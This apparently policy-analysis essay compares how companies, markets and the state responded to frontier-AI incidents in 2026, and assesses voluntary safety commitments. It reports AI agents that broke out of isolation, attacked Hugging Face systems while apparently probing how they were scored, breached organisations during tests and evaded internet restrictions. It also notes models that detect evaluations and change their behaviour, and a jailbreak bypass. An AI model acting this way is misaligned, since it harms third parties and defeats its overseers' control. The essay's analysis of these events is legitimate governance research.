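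Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. The company said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that if officials held every developer to this standard, nobody could release a new frontier model. It added that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

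Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger. But Anthropic was testing its own defences, and Commerce has not published a competing result.

The Commerce Department gave its fullest explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler testified to a House committee. Kessler runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A newspaper had reported that Amazon's chief executive warned the White House, but Kessler would not confirm this. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

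Commerce could act quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. Kessler said these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Six days after the order, House members questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute it cited (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

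Commerce also stretched its legal authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the bureau had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A Fable 5 customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that a rival could send the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. However, the export rules let a company show foreigners in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas his order covered every foreigner. A customer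 with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

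Some of the order's effects probably lasted after it ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests then go to the older Opus 4.8. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, have staff work beside official testers, and provide computing power for the tests. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

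The dispute also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to start drafting a voluntary standard for scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It took a binding order, though a clumsy one, to make this work urgent. Anthropic's proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, Commerce and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same thing on 12 June.

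### Was GLM-5.2 the market's reply?

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that "the market's reply came the next day", when the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it. They merge two dates. Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service access on Saturday 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). So for the first three days, customers had another hosted service that its owner could switch off, and open weights are supposed to end that dependence.

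Z.ai used the order in its marketing. Its founder, Jie Tang, wrote that the sudden restriction of certain frontier models was "deeply regrettable" and announced that the new model would open at 5:21. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) interprets that time as a deliberate reference to the minute Anthropic received its letter. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, also finds the Saturday launch unusual and sees opportunism in it, but he connects it with a different grievance, Anthropic's hidden safeguards against AI researchers.

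GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and a modified design, so Z.ai must have done nearly all the work of building and testing it before Lutnick wrote his letter. The order therefore cannot have prompted Z.ai to develop the model, though it may have influenced the hour of the launch and very probably influenced the wording.

Close timing is also weaker evidence when many companies release models often. Suppose five Chinese developers each release a new model every 60 days, on dates unrelated to events in Washington. The chance that at least one releases a model in the four days after any given event is nearly 30%. Showing that the order brought GLM-5.2's release forward would require something like an internal schedule with a later date. Lambert has heard from several Chinese laboratories that they used to publish weights within hours of finishing training, so a prompt release doesn't need a political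 explanation.

A second possible market reaction is the 32.8% rise in Z.ai's shares on Monday 15 June, reported in Caixin Global's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026), which uses the company's former name. But investors were reacting to at least three pieces of news at once: the order, the new model, and favourable assessments from JPMorgan and Bank of America, which NDTV's *This AI Firm's Stock Jumped 33% After US Government Restricts Access* describes. The banks may have been thinking about the order too. The shares had fallen 45% from their peak on 29 May, as the date approached when early investors could sell, according to Caixin Global's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). Even after the jump, they were 27% below that peak.

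Even if the order caused the whole rise in Z.ai's share price, that rise doesn't constrain Anthropic the way losing customers would. For most customers, GLM-5.2 was an imperfect substitute for Fable 5, since CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A customer who had lost Fable 5 could return to Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 was much cheaper. Willison found that most hosts charged $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of text), while Opus cost $25. Once customers had downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, Washington also couldn't turn the model off by sending a letter.

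That last advantage could change what buyers ask for over several years. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk, and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, was urging customers to use open weights to control their own fate. These are sales pitches and don't show how many buyers switched.

### The Hugging Face attack

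The Fable 5 order responded to a danger demonstrated in a test. A real attack followed a month later, between 11 and 13 July, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face. METR, a research group that tests AI models, examined the agents' records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

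Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and it then moved to contain them. Developers may know their systems best, and they can change their safeguards overnight, but only after they notice a problem.

Three days later, on 23 July, members of the House unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). They drafted it impressively fast, but a bill gives nobody any power until it becomes law. By the end of November, 142 days after the attack began, Congress had not passed a law of this kind.

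Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, about two months after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). It is less clear when the Federal Trade Commission's investigation began. An official confirmed it on 30 September, and Baker Botts presents it as a consequence of a series of break-ins. But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

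### The training pauses

OpenAI's larger response came in August and affected development, not just release. On 18 August it said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and it is one way developers teach agents to pursue goals over many steps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

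Concern about OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6 Astra might have led a company to slow down even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model would reach the "critical" level in its own safety framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the first in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The pause came six months after Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause.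 But at least three months passed between the first breach and the disclosure.

OpenAI stopped work again in September. On 20 September an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI ended that training run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, which let a model act on other software. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives this sequence, which puts the wider pause at most five days after the incident. Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents during the summer, which would make the delay weeks or months.

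Three days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the best example of a company holding back a model before the public could use it. The decision was also costly if Dean Ball is right that developers earn their return in the first few months after release. However, the gap was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market in November. Its release does not by itself show that OpenAI had solved the problem.

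### The response lags compared

The table counts days from the first day of each triggering event. A dash means that no clear reaction of that kind stands out.

| Triggering event | First company action | First market reaction | First state action | Response lag in days | Binding, and did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos's ability to find software flaws, April | Anthropic restricts access in the same announcement | – | Executive order on voluntary testing, 2 June | Company 0; state 33 to 62 | Neither was binding; Mythos 5 was still restricted in June |
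| Release of Fable 5, 9 June | Amazon researchers find a bypass, exact date unclear | Z.ai shares rise, 15 June | Export order, 12 June | State 3; market 6 | Order binding; withdrawn after 18 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July; OpenAI starts containing its agents, 20 July | – | House bill, 23 July | Hugging Face 5; OpenAI 9; bill 12; announcement of OpenAI's pause 38 | Pause voluntary and over by 28 August; bill not law by 30 November |
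| Breaches by Anthropic's models, from April | Disclosure, 30 July; pause announced, 31 August | – | – | Disclosure at least 91; announcement of pause at least 123 | Voluntary; several weeks |
| OpenAI agent gets past a restriction, 20 September | Wider pause, by 25 September | – | – | At most 5 | Voluntary; no fixed end |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fails internal tests, date unclear | Release shelved, reported 28 September | – | – | Unclear | Voluntary; successor released in November |

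An executive order can evidently be as fast as a company's response. Commerce acted three days after the release of Fable 5, while OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI first had to discover that its agents were the attackers, whereas Commerce had Amazon's findings to work from. Without them, the government might have taken much longer to act in June. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" because they host the models and can alert officials.

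Amazon's actions don't fit well with the theory of market-driven standards. It could in principle have stopped offering Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed the bypass, but public reports suggest that it took its concerns to the government instead. None of the other cases clearly shows a customer, insurer or investor forcing a change. Such pressure can go unseen. For example, a bank that insists on better safeguards before renewing a contract won't announce when it did so. Still, the cases give little support to the claim that markets act first.

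The events of 2026 support the case for voluntary action better than the case for state regulation. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April before anyone ordered it to, and the government took at least a month to follow with a scheme that was itself voluntary. But most of the pauses came after a company's own agents had already broken into something or escaped a restriction. Developers often acted quickly once they knew of a problem, but they were less good at preventing it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was preventive, but it followed a summer of incidents that had made the danger hard to ignore.

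### Acting before the government does

A company may also act first because it expects an order. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5, another developer began launching a model that Graylin and Rosenwasser identify as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, the developer limited the launch at the government's request, and it called the arrangement a short-term step. No order required OpenAI to limit the launch, but an order two weeks earlier had taken a competitor's best product off the market.

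Suppose a new model earns $500 million a month, and the company thinks that refusing such a request carries a one-in-four chance of an 18-day shutdown. The shutdown would cost $300 million, so the expected loss from refusing is $75 million, and the company should accept any restriction that costs less. Because the government would issue no order, the restriction would look voluntary in a list of dates.

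Kessler encouraged companies to reason this way. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June executive order. That makes the voluntary scheme stronger than its written terms, at least for closed American models.

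The evidence that companies feared the state is weaker for the later pauses. The House bill came before OpenAI's announcement in August, and the company could see that more inquiries were likely. But a company also has other reasons to pause when its agents break into other firms' computers, because such agents bring lawsuits and bad publicity and can't be sold safely. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came one day before the White House accord, but that timing is no better as evidence of cause than the gap between the Fable 5 order and GLM-5.2.

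Influence also ran from companies to the state. Anthropic says it worked closely with several federal agencies while they developed the approach in the June executive order. That approach, like OpenAI's limited launch, was therefore a partly governmental and partly corporate response.

### How typical these cases are

The prominent cases make both sides look faster than they usually are. The bureau that stopped Fable 5 within three days had not added any entity to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures cited by S&P Global. It had also not acted on a letter that four congressional committee chairmen sent that same month about other high-risk technologies. The bureau can therefore act within three days when a secretary takes a personal interest in one company, but its normal pace is slower.

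Company records have a similar bias, because an incident enters them only when somebody notices it and makes it public. A table drawn up in June would have left out the Anthropic breaches that began in April. This one still omits incidents that companies never detected, or fixed without telling anyone, and dangers that officials considered but decided not to act on.

The cases are also narrow, since nearly all concern cybersecurity and two American developers of closed models. Break-ins are easier to notice than some other harms because they happen at a particular time and have a victim who can complain. A company's power over its customers can grow gradually with no particular victim to complain, and help with a biological weapon might stay hidden until someone used it. No case involves a developer withdrawing an open-weight model. Lutnick's order worked because Anthropic could turn off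 Fable 5 for everyone in an evening.

In the last months of 2026, more restrictions followed without an incident to prompt them. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers from the start. The government's main step was a meeting on 3 December that set voluntary deadlines for the White House accord. By then, three bills before Congress proposed giving the government a standing power to block dangerous models. If one passes, officials facing another case like Fable 5 could act under a law written for that purpose, though the first order might still take more than three days if it is challenged in court.

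## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026 because of what their models had just done, not because an earlier promise obliged them to. A voluntary standard is more demanding because a company has to keep a promise it made in advance, when doing so may have become expensive. The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 are now old enough to check. Older industries have longer records, some of which include measurements of pollution or accidents.

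### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had done by the end of 2024.

The commitments did not define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions. One commitment, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

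The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI, Scale AI and Palantir each scored 37%, though the paper's detailed table lists Scale AI at 40% and Palantir at 47%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

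| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 6 |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
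| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The paper reports two averages for protecting model weights because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. With either average, this commitment had the least public evidence behind it.

The 92% average for marking AI-generated content overstates how well companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and got full credit with nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84%. Scores on the individual questions also suggest that companies did best where a commitment served their commercial interests. All sixteen published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let its testers examine their models.

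A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to disclose how it detects disloyal employees. Companies may therefore have done more than their scores show. But the researchers were generous in places. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

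The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the scores mostly reflect how careful each company was to begin with, and the commitments did little to constrain them.

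### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

One commitment that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is much easier to check. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, described a flurry of new or updated frameworks from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. The deadline evidently had some effect. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework by late 2025. These included all three Chinese signatories, among them Zhipu (now Z.ai), which developed the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

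A published safety framework may still be weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so a lack of known better practices does not fully explain the low scores.

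The widest gap was in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The best available practices would score 75% in this area, but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. This gap is hard to excuse because companies can appoint an auditor without solving any open scientific problem.

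Vague wording is a more basic problem. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing, or will act "as appropriate", and a company can hardly break such a commitment. Every framework also scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has exceeded its limit.

These scores measure how much companies promise, whereas the White House study measured what they could show they had done. A company's score therefore doesn't show whether it follows its framework. The researchers used other high-risk industries as the benchmark and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A review reported in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments,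 study finds* (2026) likewise found in July 2026 that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic made its most important change to its commitments openly. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a dangerous ability, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons, and to pause if it could not do so in time. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge to pause.

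Anthropic's main argument, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive at the company told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

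In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that the tests meant to trigger the promises had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but this largely didn't happen. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone, citing the research organisation RAND's judgement that the strictest level is "currently not possible".

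The new policy divides the old promises in two. Anthropic says it will keep its existing safeguards whatever others do, but it now presents many stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

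1. Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs.

Conditional promises can work better than unconditional ones. Take the invented companies A and B from the case for binding law. If A promises to test whatever happens, B earns $550 million by skipping its tests and $400 million by running them, so B skips. If A promises to test only when B does, B earns $400 million by testing and $200 million by skipping, so both companies test. This requires that A can see what B did and that B believes A will keep its word.

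Anthropic's conditions are much harder to meet than A's. The first promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. With several competitors, one careless developer is enough to cancel the second promise, and B's good behaviour no longer guarantees A's. Neither promise requires a delay in the situation that most worries Anthropic, a close race in which somebody is careless.

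*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is critical but mildly favourable overall. They worry that the new version makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a company that pauses sends a costly signal that the danger is real, whereas a report in which it admits high risk but justifies release will get much less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken theirs without adding any new reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

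Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause even before it dropped its pledge to do so. They point out that the pledge had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless believed that the pledge was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a pledge it would abandon under pressure. They add that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. That seems right, since its argument for dropping the pledge is close to the standard argument for a law.

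Later revisions restored some of the pledge's language but not the obligation to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy did not cover. Even without the pledge, Anthropic paused some risky training in August, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, but nobody outside the company could have insisted on it.

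### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

A company breaks a commitment when its conduct falls short of the text in force, and rewrites it when it changes the text first. Outsiders can detect a rewrite by comparing the old and new versions, if the company publishes both. They can detect a breach only if they know what happened inside the company, which they usually have to learn from the company itself.

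In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it missed some of the policy's requirements in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days past the three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal. These were small breaches, and the company deserves credit for reporting them. But the revised policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, so the same delay would no longer be a breach.

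In 2018, after employee protests, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google officially removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Google changed the text before acting against it, but that did not help anyone who had relied on the promise.

The law does, however, treat breaking a commitment differently from rewriting it. California's SB 53 and the federal rule against deception both apply to the promise in force at the time, so a company that expects to break its promise has a reason to rewrite it first. Well-advised companies can therefore be expected to almost never break a voluntary commitment, so a low count of breaches would be poor evidence that commitments constrain what companies do.

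A company can still have good reasons to rewrite a commitment. A rule that made sense for chatbots in 2023 may be useless for agents that run for days, and nobody benefits if a company spends money on an obsolete test. Timing helps distinguish learning from evasion, because a change is more suspicious if it comes just before the old rule would have required something burdensome.

Anthropic's record on keeping its voluntary commitments is mixed. It says it restructured its safety policy before its models reached the higher levels. But on 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had passed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. Passing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one in its new policy,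 although it had already done some of the required work by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model. Similarly, in May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to stop, the same month it first applied the standard to a model.

The Seoul commitments are harder to rewrite because many companies made them together. They include a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep severe risks below its thresholds. Anthropic's current policy seems hard to reconcile with this promise, though Anthropic has not said that any of its models exceeds a threshold. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so it can change what the promise requires of it without changing the wording.

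### What happened in older industries

None of these studies measures whether anybody was safer. Research on older industries does, or comes closer to it.

American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and worker safety. At first the programme had no outside inspection or explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tracked toxic emissions from US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. After adjusting for plant size and type of production, they found that members improved more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined. One likely reason is that a polluting company could benefit from the programme's reputation without following its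 codes.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, did better. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the closely related standard for AI management, it covers a company's procedures without setting limits on results. An outside auditor has to certify each site. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with government pollution rules than uncertified ones. Their *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more. Well-run sites may be more likely to seek a certificate, so Potoski and Prakash accounted for each site's earlier record and used statistical methods to correct for the choice to join, though such corrections are never complete.

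*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), examines when companies act on promises to regulate themselves, using records from industrial plants subject to the US Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they mainly wanted the threat to go away. Plants with a poor compliance record were also less likely to follow through.

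The nuclear industry is the usual success story. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident that March. Its teams, which included staff from other operators, inspected every plant. INPO graded the plants confidentially and showed chief executives how their plants compared with others. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) uses interviews and documents to describe how this pressure changed the way companies ran their reactors. Safety indicators improved during the 1980s, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. But the study has no comparison group, since every operator belonged to INPO, and the government tightened its own rules in the same years.

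Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure was sometimes too weak on its own. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and the company changed its leadership.

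| Programme | Outside inspection | Sanction | Does one member's accident hurt all? | Regulator in the background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Not required | None explicit | Partly, through reputation | Yes | Members improved more slowly |
| ISO 14001 | Yes, by certifiers | Loss of certificate | Little | Yes | Better compliance, lower emissions |
| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | Yes, by government | Legal penalties | Little | Yes, with varying attention | Better where regulators watched closely |
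| INPO | Yes, by peers | Poor grade seen by other chief executives | Strongly | Yes, able to close plants | Safety improved, but no comparison group |

All four programmes had a regulator in the background, including the one that failed, so having a regulator was not enough. The clearest difference between Responsible Care, which failed, and the other three is that it lacked outside inspection. ISO 14001 seems to have helped even though its sanctions were modest and its members were not much exposed to one another's accidents. A comparison of four programmes with different goals cannot prove which feature made the difference, but it gives little support for relying on promises that nobody checks.

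### What frontier AI has and lacks

Frontier AI has some outside inspection, and will have more if companies keep the White House accord of September 2026, but it lacks common rules for inspectors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. To limit such conflicts, Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and those whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. But the policy requires this outside review only when a report on an extremely capable model omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, asks for it.

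Inspecting an AI model is also harder than inspecting a factory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, so even full access to the weights and training records may not show how a model will act later. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Inspectors can still check whether a company ran its tests, secured its weights and followed its own rules. The ISO 14001 studies are encouraging about that kind of inspection, though they relied on outcomes that researchers could measure.

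Sanctions for breaking voluntary commitments are weak, and the White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalty. Employees can apply some pressure from inside, but they may lose their jobs for it. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that in October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". Their account does not establish why they lost their jobs, but other employees will have noticed it.

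The nuclear comparison is weakest on shared exposure. A serious accident at one reactor could have turned the public against all of them, and most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they gained nothing from another utility's trouble. AI companies, however, compete for the same customers. When the government's export order took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, competitors had a chance to win its business. A disaster large enough to bring strict rules for everyone would hurt all of them, but smaller incidents may hurt one company and help its competitors. Foreign developers of open-weight models are even less exposed to what American voters or regulators decide after an accident.

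Government oversight of these commitments is uneven. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. In the United States, the Trump administration has dropped its predecessor's reporting requirements, presented the accord as an alternative to regulation and made pointed threats about export controls. If Short and Toffel's findings carry over, the American combination is unfortunate, because steady surveillance helped companies keep their promises and explicit threats made them less likely to. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

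Frontier developers may yet build something closer to INPO. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to CNN reporting cited by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The talks grew out of Demis Hassabis's July proposal and began before September's alarm over AI safety. INPO could inspect every American reactor because every operator joined, and reactors changed little between visits. An AI testing body would have to keep up with models that, by Robinson's estimate, follow one another within weeks, and it would need some way to reach developers that don't join.

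## Whether competition from open models slows the frontier

Dean Ball argues that open-weight models leave developers too little time to earn back what they spend on a model. If he is right, open models slow even companies that have promised nothing, because every developer has to pay for its next model, whereas a voluntary commitment can bind only the companies that make it. His argument rests on simple arithmetic, which can be compared with what companies have earned and spent.

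### What a lead is worth

Let C be the cost of developing a model, R its monthly revenue, m the share of revenue left after running costs, and L the number of months before an open model catches up. If all revenue stops at that point, a company should invest when

R × m × L > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is $10 billion, R is $2 billion and m is 0.5. Each month of lead then brings in $1 billion. The investment goes ahead if the lead lasts 12 months, which returns $12 billion, but not if it lasts 4 months, which returns $4 billion.

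Revenue rarely stops so suddenly, because customers have built their software around a product and some will pay for a slightly better one. If the developer keeps 70% of its revenue for another year at a 40% margin, it earns another $6.7 billion, just enough to cover the loss in the 4-month case. A larger market or cheaper training would also help.

| Invented case, in $ billion | Profit during lead | Profit afterwards | Cost | Does it pay? |
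|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month lead | 12 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 4-month lead | 4 | 0 | 10 | No |
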